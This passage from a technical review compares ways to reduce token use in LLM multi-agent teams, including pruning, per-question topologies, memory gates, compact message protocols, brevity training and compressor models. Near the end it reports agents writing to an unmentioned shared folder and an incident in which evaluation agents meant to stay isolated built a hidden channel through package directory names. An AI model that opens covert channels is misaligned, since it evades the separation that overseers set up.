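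Their results on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, also show that removing a few components too many can sharply reduce performance. An agent with 27 removable components answered 29.4% of the questions. It answered 35.0%, its best result, with 24 of them removed, but only 14.4% with all 27 removed.

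## Choosing for each task or step who works and who speaks

A pruned team is the same for every question, so it may lack an agent that a hard question needs or include agents that an easy one doesn't. Other methods therefore choose who takes part for each question, and some choose several times while the team is working.

Such a system can decide which agents run at all (who works), whose answers reach other agents (who speaks), and which of the available messages go into a particular agent's input (who reads what). These decisions save very different numbers of tokens. By the debate formula, six agents with a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers use 27,000 tokens over three rounds. The table shows how many tokens the system saves by leaving something out for the whole debate.

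| Decision | Example | Tokens saved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works | One agent does not run | 7,500 | 28% |
| Who speaks | One agent runs, but no other agent receives its answers | 3,000 | 11% |
| Who reads | One agent skips one colleague's answers | 600 | 2% |

An agent that sends no messages to the others still reads and generates text, and its answer can still count in a final vote. Dropping one agent's message to another saves little, but a system with six agents can make that choice for 30 ordered pairs in every round.

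### Forming a team for each question

An early system of this kind, DyLAN (2023), has agents rate one another's contributions while they work and drops the agents that contribute least. It still passes on everything the remaining agents write, as Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026) point out in *Learning What to Retain*. An agent also has to work before the others can rate it, so DyLAN runs some agents that turn out to be unnecessary.

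Later methods predict the team from the question, which requires examples of questions matched with good teams. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) produced such examples by trial in *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication*. They drew teams of different sizes from a fixed pool of agents, typically 2,000 teams in all, trained each team on a task and measured its accuracy. They kept the two most accurate teams for each task, which left 460 examples from general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They then trained a small neural network to reproduce these examples. The network takes descriptions of the task and the agents, and outputs each agent's probability of taking part and a link weight between 0 and 1 for every ordered pair of agents. Agents with a probability below 0.5 do not run.

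The examples record which teams were most accurate, not which used the fewest tokens. Many teams succeed on an easy task, so chance largely determines which ranks highest. Only a separate penalty on the share of agents kept favours small teams. Li and colleagues report that their method uses over 90% fewer prompt tokens, but they present this figure alongside a reduction in training steps. The saving may therefore include tokens that other methods use to search for their graphs, as AgentPrune's largest savings probably did.

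Whether a question needs a team also depends on the model answering it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate how well a model would do alone and activate fewer roles when it is likely to succeed. They give each model 48 test questions, twelve in each of four areas, ordered from easy to hard, and use the pattern of right and wrong answers as the model's fingerprint. For a new question, a network combines this fingerprint with the question's content, giving most weight to the areas the question resembles.

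To train the network, the researchers ran 14 models ten times each on 192 questions and recorded the share of correct answers, y. They then trained the network so that its role activations, which are scores between 0 and 1, average close to 1 − y. The target is 0.1 for a question the model solves nine times out of ten and 0.7 for one it solves three times out of ten. A second training signal favours roles whose descriptions resemble the question. Another network chooses the links between roles, and its penalty for each link is heavier when the model does well alone.

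On MMLU with three strong models, the method used 2,520 tokens per question, 36% fewer than the 3,954 used by G-Designer, whose graphs do not depend on the model's ability. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.0%, a gain of about four questions out of 153. With three weaker models, it rose from 74.1% to 78.7%. Without the fingerprint, the method used two and a half times as many tokens and was three points less accurate on average across three benchmarks.

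The activation target assumes that a team helps most with the questions a model gets wrong alone. If the model never solves a question, the target is to activate every role, even though copies of a model that all lack the same fact will probably all fail. It would be more relevant to measure how much more often a team succeeds than a single agent, but that would require running teams on the training questions as well.

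The estimates of solo success are also rough. On questions the network had not seen, they differed from the measured success rates by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues calculate that after about 28 questions, the method has saved as many tokens as fingerprinting a new model uses, but this leaves out the 26,880 runs that supplied the success rates. At the 830 tokens per question the fingerprints took on average, those runs would use about 22 million tokens, as much as the method saves on 15,600 questions. Developers can reuse the trained network for new models, which spreads those tokens across more models.

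### Choosing a topology for a fixed team

*Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps every member of the team and chooses only the links between them. Yu, Li and colleagues ran 50 training tasks from each benchmark with each of six topologies: a complete graph, a chain, a star and three random graphs. One network learned which topologies had succeeded with few tokens on similar questions, and another learned to predict success and token use. For a new question, the system takes up to five candidate topologies and picks the one with the best predicted balance of success and token use. This takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 400 milliseconds for earlier systems that build a graph step by step.

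Codebook Agent used 21.9% to 33.2% fewer tokens than one of those systems. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it averaged 1,611 tokens per question, compared with 2,304 for the other system. Its average score on six benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini was 84.6%, compared with 83.0% for the strongest earlier graph designer, 80.2% for DyLAN and 77.6% for a single prompt.

The earlier system preferred graphs with few links to save tokens, but in these experiments graphs with fewer links tended to use more tokens (correlation about −0.4). Yu and colleagues explain that agents wrote longer answers when they received less from others. On MATH, a chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as a complete graph, although it delivered fewer messages. This is one more reason to train such systems on measured tokens rather than the number of links. When the researchers picked at random among the same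 candidates, the team used 1,249 tokens per GSM8K question instead of 927.

They also conclude that only about six topologies are worth considering, because the network never distinguished more than six, even when it had room for 64. But the training data contained only six, so this result was close to inevitable and is weak evidence about untried graphs.

Choosing a new graph for every question added little accuracy over the best fixed graph, which came within 1.4 points of every generated one. Wang, Xu and colleagues similarly found that the best fixed workflow nearly matched tailored ones. The best fixed graph was the complete graph on MATH, the star on HumanEval with identical agents, and the chain on MMLU. A developer would have to test several graphs to find the best one, but Codebook Agent needs the same kind of runs for its training.

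### Deciding who speaks in a round

Agents that already agree in a debate often resend the same answer to each other. S²-MAD, a 2025 debate method, has agents send only new content. It reportedly uses up to 94.5% fewer tokens than an ordinary debate and loses less than two points of accuracy.

The debate formula helps to interpret the 94.5% saving. Every method needs the agents' opening answers, because without them there is nothing to compare. With the same prompt and answer lengths as before, the opening answers of twelve agents take 6,000 tokens, and the full debate over three rounds takes 97,200. If every agent stopped after its opening answer, the saving would be 93.8%. With three agents, it could not exceed 81%. A saving of 94.5% therefore requires a baseline debate that uses very many tokens, and a debate reduced that far is close to a set of independent answers.

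In *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each agent chooses one of six options in every round. It can work alone, send its answer to everyone, send it to one agent, collect everyone's answers, pass its answer to the next agent for checking, or exchange answers with one partner. Together, these choices form the communication graph for that round. Every agent runs in every round, whichever option it chooses, so the system decides only who speaks.

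A small network estimates the value of each option for each agent. During training, a second network combines the agents' values into one value for the whole team, under the constraint that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then take its own best option without consulting the others, and the combination is also the best one for the team by the networks' estimates. The reward for a run is

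$$R = aC - b\,\min\left(\frac{T}{10{,}000},\,1\right),$$

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens used, and a and b are weights. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a was 1.25 and b was 0.10. A correct answer that took 2,000 tokens earns 1.23, and one that took 10,000 earns 1.15. Using the extra 8,000 tokens therefore pays if it raises the chance of a correct answer by 6.4 percentage points. Beyond 10,000 tokens, further tokens cost nothing.

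After training on fifteen examples from each field, agents mostly broadcast on competition mathematics and mostly worked alone on programming problems that the model nearly always solved anyway. On MMLU-Pro they mixed targeted messages with exchanges between pairs of agents. On one competition problem, all three agents first shared their reasoning. The reviewing agent then collected the others' answers and found that one agent had miscounted by one.

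On 70 MMLU-Pro questions, the Agent Q-Mix team used 112,000 tokens, while other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. It answered 65 questions correctly, compared with 52 for a single direct prompt. Jiang and colleagues also compare it with a "single-agent" baseline that used 97,000 tokens. That baseline is Lobster, a commercial framework that their accuracy table lists in multi-agent mode, so the figure does not measure how many tokens one agent would use.

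Agent Q-Mix's total of 1,600 tokens per question is surprisingly low. Three agents working for two rounds and a final agent make seven calls, an average of about 230 tokens per call. Those tokens have to cover the role's instructions, a question with up to ten options, any messages and the answer. The count may leave out some of the input or the model's hidden reasoning.

*Route, Communicate, and Reason* (Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2026) presents GRADE, a system of six agents built on three small models. GRADE chooses which agents to run and which answers to drop. The agents answer separately and never read one another's text. The system converts each answer into a list of numbers, and a final component combines the lists. For every ordered pair of agents, GRADE learns whether one agent's list can influence the other's. This selection therefore saves no text tokens, but the results show how it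 affects accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, GRADE scored 78.2% with about half the pairs open, 76.1% with all of them open and 72.8% with none. Two or three agents were usually active on these questions, so half the pairs means between one and three links.

GRADE's choice of how many agents to run mattered less than its mask. It ran an average of 2.1 agents on GSM8K and 3.8 on AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition. Across four benchmarks it scored 63.9%, while a version that always ran three agents scored 63.5%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 1.6 points. Fixed teams of one and five agents scored 52.8% and 62.1%, respectively.

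### A gate that decides what each agent reads

Rajib and colleagues run one agent at a time, for at most six steps, and keep a shared memory of earlier answers. At each step, the system chooses a role and one of five models for the agent. A retrieval gate then selects which stored answers go into the agent's input. After the agent answers, a write gate determines whether its answer is added to the memory. A stopping rule then determines whether to run another step or pass the stored answers to an agent that writes the final one.

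The write gate gives each new answer a score that rises with relevance and falls with repetition:

$$\omega = \lambda\,\text{sim}(y, c) - (1-\lambda)\max_j \text{sim}(y, y_j).$$

Here y is the new answer, c is the question together with the progress so far, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the stored answers. The function sim measures how similar two texts are, and λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty. The system stores the answer with probability σ(β(ω − θ)), where θ is a threshold, β sets how sharply the probability changes around it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets λ, β and θ.

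Suppose a shop receives 18 boxes of 24 pens and sends three boxes back, and the question is how many pens it keeps. The first agent overlooks the return and answers 432, and the system stores that answer. A second agent makes the same mistake. A third, acting as inspector, notices the return and answers 360. The table uses made-up values of 0.6 for λ, 10 for β and 0.2 for θ.

| New answer | Relevance | Similarity to stored answer | Score | Chance of storage |
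|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent repeats the solution, 432 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Inspector repeats the solution with the return included, 360 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Inspector writes only the correction | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 69% |

The gate rightly tends to leave out the repetition. But a correction in nearly the same words also looks like a repetition, because measures of textual similarity mostly capture topic and wording and can miss a single changed number. Training may help by adjusting how the system compares texts, but the text encoder stays fixed. If the inspector writes only what has changed, its message is shorter and more likely to get through.

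If the system fails to store the correction, no later agent can retrieve it, the agent that writes the final answer sees only 432, and the inspector's work is wasted. A mistake by the retrieval gate does less damage. The gate includes each stored answer with a probability that depends on how well it suits the question and the role and model of the agent about to act. If it leaves out the correction, that agent misses it, but the correction stays in memory for later agents and for the final one.

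To train the gates, Rajib and colleagues run the system six times on each question, with different random choices each time. A run scores one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty for its cost. Training then makes every choice in a run that scores above the six-run average more likely, and every choice in a run that scores below it less likely. If four runs are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.67 before costs, so the right runs are 0.33 above it and the wrong ones 0.67 below. If the system stored the correction in the four right runs and dropped it in the other two, storing such answers becomes more likely. So does every other choice in the four right runs, useful or not, and the effects of irrelevant choices average out only over many questions.

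When all six runs on a question succeed or all six fail, correctness cancels out and only differences in cost remain, so the gates learn only to reduce cost. They can learn when silence is harmful only from questions where it sometimes changes the result. When Ghosh and Chakraborty trained GRADE, they gave a correct answer two points and kept the cost penalty at about 0.12 or less, because a system that learned early to run few agents might never learn what the others could contribute.

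In tests, the write gate stored between 33% and 40% of answers. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, runs averaged 2.9 steps, so the final agent received about 1.2 stored answers. The published procedure does not guarantee that any answer is stored. If each decision were independent, a three-step run would end with an empty memory 22% of the time, and the final agent would have only the question.

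### Where the memory system saves its tokens

Rajib and colleagues compared their system with one that passes the full history to every agent and also uses it to choose roles and models. They measured cost in tokens, weighted by the size of the model that processed them. The gated system cost 40% less on GSM-Hard and 53% less on HumanEval, with practically the same accuracy. It would be natural to credit the gates, but the researchers also switched off each part in turn, with this result:

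| Version | GSM-Hard accuracy | GSM-Hard cost | HumanEval accuracy | HumanEval cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 70.6% | 0.587 | 89.8% | 0.032 |
| No write gate | 66.7% | 0.621 | 84.4% | 0.037 |
| No retrieval gate | 69.2% | 0.488 | 85.9% | 0.034 |
| Neither gate | 68.0% | 0.447 | 83.6% | 0.033 |
| No early stopping | 70.1% | 0.840 | 86.7% | 0.086 |

Without either gate, the cost hardly changed on HumanEval and fell by 24% on GSM-Hard. Without early stopping, it rose by 170% on HumanEval and by 43% on GSM-Hard. Most of the saving therefore comes from choosing who works, so that fewer agents run. This fits the debate formula, in which leaving out one agent saves far more than skipping one message.

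The gates seem to matter more for accuracy. The percentages on HumanEval imply a test of 128 problems, of which the system solved 115 with both gates and 107 with neither. But the comparison system that passed on the full history solved 114, so reading everything did no visible harm there. The version without gates may have done worse because of how its other parts responded to a longer input, not because of the input itself.

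### What models do when the choice is theirs

Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave agents a message board and let them decide whether to use it. They tested 13 models, each in groups of five copies. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test each function at only eight points. All five agents had the same functions, so they could pool their results to get up to 40 points for each. The instructions mentioned the board but not the other agents or the shared functions, and posting carried no penalty.

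Some models never posted to the board, including GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Among the models that did post, a group of five agents sent about 5 messages per run with Claude Fable 5.1, 28 with GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 35 with GPT-6 Astra. Models that did better alone generally posted more. Only Argon, Sol and Astra clearly benefited from the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0.5, Argon's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, while Sol and Astra each gained about 0.1.

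Argon gained about three times as much as Astra with fewer messages, probably because its agents wrote earlier. In a run that the researchers examined closely, Argon's agents asked one another early to hold back their tests and then divided up the remaining ones. Astra's agents first exchanged results after using seven of their eight tests, when there was little left to plan. Fable's agents typically checked the board while it was still empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. When they had 16 or 32 tests per function, no other agent read any of those summaries.

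In another experiment, the researchers varied how many functions the agents had in common. With 16 tests per function, Sol's groups posted about 3.5 messages before any agent read another's post, whether they shared all their functions or none. After that, they posted 7.7 more if they shared none and 31.8 more if they shared all of them. Agents can therefore judge from a few messages whether further talk is worthwhile, which a gate that receives only the question cannot do. But they did not always talk when it would have helped most. With only four tests per function, Sol and Astra gained little because their agents often asked for general advice rather than specific data.

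The agents faced no penalty for sending messages, so the experiment does not show whether models would use them more sparingly if each one carried a penalty. All five agents were also copies of the same model, which may have made it easier for them to agree on a format.

A gate controls only the channels that pass through it. Eichhorn and colleagues also removed the message board and left a note from an invented agent, asking for data, in a shared folder that the instructions did not mention. Agents running on Sol and Astra wrote messages there in every run with four or eight tests per function. Agents running on Luna wrote none, although 149 of the 150 found the note. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to make contact. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during evaluations found a channel by themselves. They created directory names in a shared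 store of software packages that other agents could read, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

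## Saying less in words

Selective activation saves nothing on a message that the recipient needs. Such a message can still be shortened, because an agent's ordinary output contains much that no other agent will use. The agent can be instructed or trained to leave this material out, or a separate model can rewrite the message before delivery. In all three methods, the message is still text.

### Five styles of message

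*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five message styles in two kinds of team, using Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

One team was a pair of agents that answered questions from HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of which contained the necessary facts. Each agent received five paragraphs, including one of those two, so neither could reliably answer alone. They took turns writing to each other, for at most eight turns. The other team was a pipeline of four agents, in which a planner wrote a plan, a critic reviewed it, a refiner revised it and a solver gave the answer. Its questions came from the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

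| Style | What the next agent receives | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Full output | Everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning | Highest token use in the pipeline with every model, and never clearly the best score |
| Concise generation | The output of a model with its reasoning mode switched off | The pipeline |
| Conclusion only | The final answer without the reasoning | The pair |
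| Brief summary | A short free-form summary of the turn | Unstable: good in some runs with the smallest model, behind simpler styles with larger ones |
| Artifact only | The product of the agent's role, such as the plan or the critique | About three times the tokens in the pair, and weak in the pipeline with the smallest model |

Concise generation shortens an agent's reasoning as well as its messages. This does little harm in the pair, where an agent often only has to find a fact and pass it on. In the pipeline, the solver depends on a good plan and a good critique, and both get worse when the agents writing them reason less.

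Sending only the conclusion worked fairly well in the pipeline, because each agent could use the fixed order of roles to interpret what it received. In the pair, an agent that receives only a tentative answer doesn't learn what evidence its partner saw or what is still missing. Similarly, agents failed at Chu and Shen's connector task when they sent probabilities instead of the types they had seen, because the probabilities did not carry enough information.

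Artifact-only messages often gave the best scores in the pair, but the agents took more turns. Huang and colleagues explain that stripping a message to the bare fact also removes the cues agents use to decide when to stop. In a shared conversation, the amount agents read grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Going from four turns to seven multiplies it by 3.5, so each message would have to be less than a third as long to keep the total from rising.

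### A record with three fields

Huang and colleagues concluded that a recipient needs the sender's product and also needs to know what the sender did or wants done, and on what evidence. Their protocol, PACT, has each agent write a record with three fields. The agent can reason at any length beforehand, but the system adds only the record to the shared history. PACT needs no training and no second model.

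In their sample, two agents have to work out which of two magazines started first. One agent has found the date of *Arthur's Magazine* and has nothing on *First for Women*. Its record looks like this, slightly paraphrased:

| Field | Purpose | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the sender did, or what the next agent should do | Find the founding year of *First for Women* |
| State | The evidence behind the message | The sentence that dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844 |
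| Result | What the next agent can use | *Arthur's Magazine* dates from 1844; the other date is needed to compare them |

Huang and colleagues put this record at about 40 tokens and the free-form version at about 480, but about 420 of those 480 tokens are reasoning that the agent wrote before its message. The message itself is 51 words long, and the PACT record is 37. Nearly all of the saving in this example therefore comes from keeping the reasoning private, and a system that already does so should save much less.

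The state and action fields seem to matter for accuracy. The researchers tested this on HotpotQA with the smallest model, using F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, with 100 as a perfect score. The full record scored 69.9, compared with 64.9 without the action field, 65.2 without the state field, and 64.3 with the result alone. Leaving out either field lowered the score almost as much as leaving out both. Sending the result alone also used 12.9% more tokens than sending the full record, although each message was shorter. This increase is far smaller than the threefold increase for artifact-only messages, probably because the pair could take only four turns in this experiment.

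### How much PACT saved

The main comparison includes three other systems. In Chain of Agents, each agent reads only the latest message. In the free-text team, every agent reads the full history, reasoning included. In the debate, four agents exchange answers over three rounds and then vote. These are the results with the 32-billion-parameter model:

| System | HotpotQA pair: F1 | Tokens per question | Pipeline: average accuracy | Tokens per question |
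|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Agents | 54.2 | 5,871 | 71.8% | 21,939 |
| Free text | 50.1 | 8,857 | 68.0% | 32,762 |
| Debate | 60.3 | 12,258 | 73.6% | 99,676 |
| PACT | 61.5 | 4,821 | 73.7% | 19,083 |

PACT matched the debate using 39% as many tokens on HotpotQA and 19% as many in the pipeline. But the debate uses twice as many agents as the pair and makes at least twelve calls, while the pair makes at most four. On HotpotQA, the debate used at most about 1,020 tokens per call and PACT at least 1,200, so all of the saving came from making fewer calls. The free-text team and Chain of Agents are better comparisons because they have as many agents as PACT. On HotpotQA, PACT used 46% fewer tokens than the free-text team and 18% fewer than Chain of Agents, and its F1 was 11.4 and 7.3 points higher, respectively.

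Huang and colleagues also argue that stronger models make better use of compact messages. In the pipeline, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised PACT's average accuracy from 69.5% to 73.7% and cut its tokens by 21%. In the pair, PACT's tokens also fell, but its HotpotQA score dropped from 69.9 to 61.5. The other systems also scored lower with the largest model, so PACT is unlikely to be the cause, but the pair's results don't support the claim where accuracy is concerned.

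They then applied the same rule to two open-source coding agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, both running on the 14-billion-parameter model. The messages here are the agent's own earlier turns, since SWE-agent, at least, runs as a single agent. Before each tool call, the agent writes a short summary of what it needs to do, what it has observed and what it expects the step to achieve. A program between the agent and the model then deletes everything else the agent wrote in earlier turns, but keeps its tool calls and the full tool results.

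| 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Solved before | Solved with PACT | Total tokens before | Total tokens with PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 128 | 121 | 315M | 157M |
| OpenHands | 97 | 115 | 371M | 394M |

On SWE-agent, input tokens fell by 50.4% and the number of solved tasks fell by seven, or 1.4 percentage points. The researchers call this "resolve-neutral". The drop in solved tasks could easily be chance, but the result doesn't show that performance was unchanged. If we treat the two runs as independent, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about four.

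For OpenHands, Huang and colleagues report 10.3% fewer tokens per solved task. The totals in the table, calculated by multiplying tokens per solved task by the number of solved tasks, are about 6% higher with PACT than without it. Tokens per solved task fell only because the agent solved 18 more tasks, and that gain is also within the range of chance.

### Training agents to be brief

A protocol relies on the model to follow instructions, and models tend to write at length because their training rewards longer answers. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIMA*, changed the training instead. They took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, had two copies of it work together on a task, and trained it on the conversations that did best by this measure:

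$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{token}}\,R_{\text{token}} + \lambda_{\text{loss}}\,\frac{1}{R_{\text{loss}}}.$$

R_task is the score on the task. R_token is the length of the conversation divided by the length of the longest conversation sampled for the same task. R_loss is low when the original, untrained model assigns the text high probability, so the last term rewards ordinary, readable language. The two λs set the weight of each term. Because the length penalty is relative, cutting a conversation from 50 tokens to 10 raises the reward as much as cutting one from 500 to 100, and the incentive to be brief does not weaken as the agents improve.

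A model tends to write in the same style every time, so the conversations available for training would vary little. Chen and colleagues therefore first asked for conversations in different formats, such as lists or JSON, a notation for structured data. They kept the best conversation for each task, dropped the weakest 30% of these, and trained the model on the rest with the format instructions removed. The model learned to use compact formats without being told to.

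They then repeated a cycle of generating, ranking and training. In one version, the model learned to imitate the best conversations. Another used direct preference optimisation, which trained the model on pairs of continuations of the same conversation to make the better one more probable and the worse one less so. To find these pairs, they treated each conversation as a tree and branched off from its promising turns, which gave 24 conversations per task. A hybrid version alternated between the two methods.

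The table compares the hybrid with an untrained debating pair and with self-consistency, which samples eight answers from one untrained model and takes the most common. The scores are F1 for the first two benchmarks, where the agents hold different evidence, and accuracy for the others.

| Benchmark | Debate: score | Tokens | Self-consistency: score | Tokens | Optima: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
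| HotpotQA | 28.4 | 571 | 33.8 | 996 | 55.6 | 63 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.9 | 544 | 28.7 | 1,053 | 74.2 | 55 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 515 | 80.3 | 1,829 | 80.4 | 247 |
| MATH | 29.8 | 1,518 | 35.7 | 2,601 | 29.3 | 488 |
| MMLU | 51.5 | 517 | 54.0 | 1,056 | 60.2 | 57 |

The most quoted saving, 88.5%, is for GSM8K, where a pair of agents trained by preference optimisation matched self-consistency with that much less text. Self-consistency uses one model answering many times. Compared with the debate, the hybrid saved 52% on GSM8K and up to 90% on the other benchmarks in the table.

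These comparisons favor Optima because its model had trained on each benchmark's type of question and none of the baselines had. The gains therefore mix better communication with ordinary practice at the task. Some of the improvement on HotpotQA may also come from learning to give a bare answer, since F1 falls when an answer contains extra words. The token counts seem to cover only what the agents wrote, because a single answer on HotpotQA took 124 tokens, fewer than the passages an agent has to read first contain. The passages stay the same length, so the proportional saving in total tokens must be smaller than the table shows.

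On 2WikiMultiHopQA, removing the length penalty from the training reward made conversations four to five times as long. The hybrid's F1 fell by 10.7 points, but the version trained with preference optimisation alone gained 6.8, so brevity sometimes reduces accuracy. Removing the readability term shortened the hybrid's messages from 55 tokens to 38 and lowered its F1 from 74.2 to 66.7.

In one example, the question was which of four events changes the Earth's surface most slowly: an earthquake, a landslide, a volcano or wind. Without the readability term, the solver gave clipped notes ending in "volcano", and the critic accepted the answer. With the term, the solver also chose the volcano but wrote out the claim that an eruption causes the slowest change. Because the critic could see this claim, it could reject it. It suggested a natural force with constant activity, and the pair settled on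 wind. The readability term also keeps the exchange in a form that people can check, unlike methods that pass internal states instead of text.

Training transferred between datasets within a field. The preference-trained pair reached 77.9% on GSM8K after training only on MATH, compared with 78.5% after training on GSM8K itself. The hybrid scored 54.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA after training on HotpotQA, well below the 74.2 it reached with direct training but still twice the debate's score. Training on mathematics did not transfer well to general science questions. Training took about 12 hours per benchmark on eight GPUs, except for MATH, which took about 24, so the method suits teams that will answer many similar questions.

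### A separate model as compressor

Developers often cannot retrain the models they use, but they can add a small model, the compressor, that shortens text before a larger one, the predictor, processes it. He et al. varied the sizes of both to see where computing power helps most.

On LongHealth, a set of questions about long clinical records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 compressor with a 7-billion-parameter one made the system 1.6 times as accurate. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama predictor with a 405-billion-parameter one improved accuracy by no more than 12% on LongHealth and by 1% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. He and colleagues advise developers to spend on the compressor first. This makes sense because a predictor cannot recover a test result that the summary omitted. But the comparison starts with a very weak compressor and an already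 strong predictor, and the researchers found that larger predictors stopped helping much only above some size between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The larger compressor also wrote summaries 4.6 times shorter. It has 4.7 times as many parameters, so if the computation needed to write a summary is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the two compressors need almost the same amount. He and colleagues report an increase of only 1.3% with the larger one. But their estimate includes only the tokens that the compressor writes. Its input is much longer than its output, and reading the same record takes the 7-billion-parameter model 4.7 times as much computation.

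Telling the compressor to write three, six or nine sentences made little difference to accuracy, so on these tasks developers could ask for the shortest version. Most of the models tested did not use a reasoning mode, and most experiments involved a single summary with no reply, so the findings may not hold for agents that discuss a problem at length.

He and colleagues also tested a research system in which GPT-4o divided a question into subtasks and small models summarised the search results. With a 14-billion-parameter compressor, the system scored 2.3% higher than GPT-4o reading the raw results and cost 28.1% as much in API fees. Those fees exclude the cost of running the compressor on the developer's own machines.

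*Token Compression in the AI Agent Lifecycle*, a survey by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, defines the goal as keeping a task's quality high while limiting the total tokens processed over all its steps. That total has to include the tokens the compressor itself reads and writes.

*MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports these extra tokens separately. When each agent in a team reads only its direct predecessors, details can get lost. If A writes to B and B writes to C, C sees A's findings only as B has restated them. The paper's method, multi-order communication, therefore also gives C the original message from A. The paper calls direct messages first-order and those from two links away second-order.

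More messages make a longer input, so a compressor, here a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, merges similar messages. It writes five versions of each merged message, with instructions to use less than half the originals' combined length, and the system keeps the version closest in meaning to the originals. In one case, two agents, a critic and a historian, had worked through the same two statements about algebraic groups and reached the same answer. The merged message gives the argument once, under both names.

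The table shows results for seven Qwen2.5 agents, each with 32 billion parameters, on the 164 HumanEval problems. Link density is the share of possible links that the team uses, and tokens are in thousands.

| Link density | Orders of message | Problems solved | Agents' tokens | Compressor's tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 136 | 728 | 0 | 728 |
| 30% | 2 | 141 | 781 | 0 | 781 |
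| 50% | 1 | 139 | 745 | 0 | 745 |
| 50% | 2 | 140 | 797 | 336 | 1,133 |
| 50% | 3 | 141 | 813 | 871 | 1,683 |
| 70% | 1 | 138 | 807 | 0 | 807 |
| 70% | 2 | 139 | 806 | 837 | 1,642 |
| 70% | 3 | 137 | 826 | 866 | 1,692 |

In three of the eight settings, the compressor used more tokens than the seven agents together. At a density of 70%, second-order messages doubled the total number of tokens, and the team solved one more problem. Most of the increase comes from the compressor reading and rewriting the same pair of messages five times. Compressor tokens are cheaper than agent tokens because the compressor is a smaller model. If the price per token were proportional to the number of parameters, the total cost at 70% density would rise by 29% instead of doubling.

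The compressor did nothing at a density of 30%, where the method gained most. With two orders, the system merges messages only when an agent has at least five, and no agent in the sparse team received that many. The team solved five more problems because agents were shown the original messages, which used 7% more tokens.

Guan and colleagues say that their method reduces communication costs. In their best example, a team of twenty agents, input fell 7%, from 1.338 million tokens with ordinary messages to 1.249 million. That figure appears to leave out the compressor, which would have had far more to merge with a team this large. The compressor is also slow. On one MMLU question with seven agents, merging alone took 80 seconds at 50% density, nearly all of it spent writing the merged messages. This kind of compression can still be worthwhile if many agents read the merged text, because the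 compressor runs once and every delivery is shorter. In this design, each agent gets its own merged set, so each merge shortens only one delivery.

### Complete messages that the recipient cannot use

A short message may contain everything the recipient needs and still lead to a wrong action. Chu and Shen treat this as a failure of utilization, and Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, analyse it for a sender with a broad view of a task and a recipient that has to take the next step. They compare the recipient's performance when it gets a compressed message with its performance when it gets the sender's full context:

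$$\Delta U = \Delta\tau - I_{\text{omit}} - \Lambda.$$

ΔU is the advantage of the compressed message over the full context. Δτ is the difficulty the recipient avoids by not working through the full context, I_omit is the relevant information the message leaves out, and Λ is how much harder the message is to use than the original because of its form. A message that omits nothing relevant (I_omit = 0) is still worse than the full context if Λ is larger than Δτ.

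Their proof uses a recipient that can follow only one kind of rule. Suppose a sensor reports a level from 0 to 7, an alarm should sound at 4 or above, and the recipient can only compare a number with a fixed threshold. Given the level itself, it is always right. Now suppose the sender replaces the levels with codes:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
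| Alarm needed | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each code stands for exactly one level, so no information is lost. But an alarm is now needed for every odd code and no even one, and the best threshold gets three of the eight cases wrong. With more levels, its error rate approaches one half, which is no better than guessing. The code can also be much shorter than the original context if the sender dropped irrelevant material.

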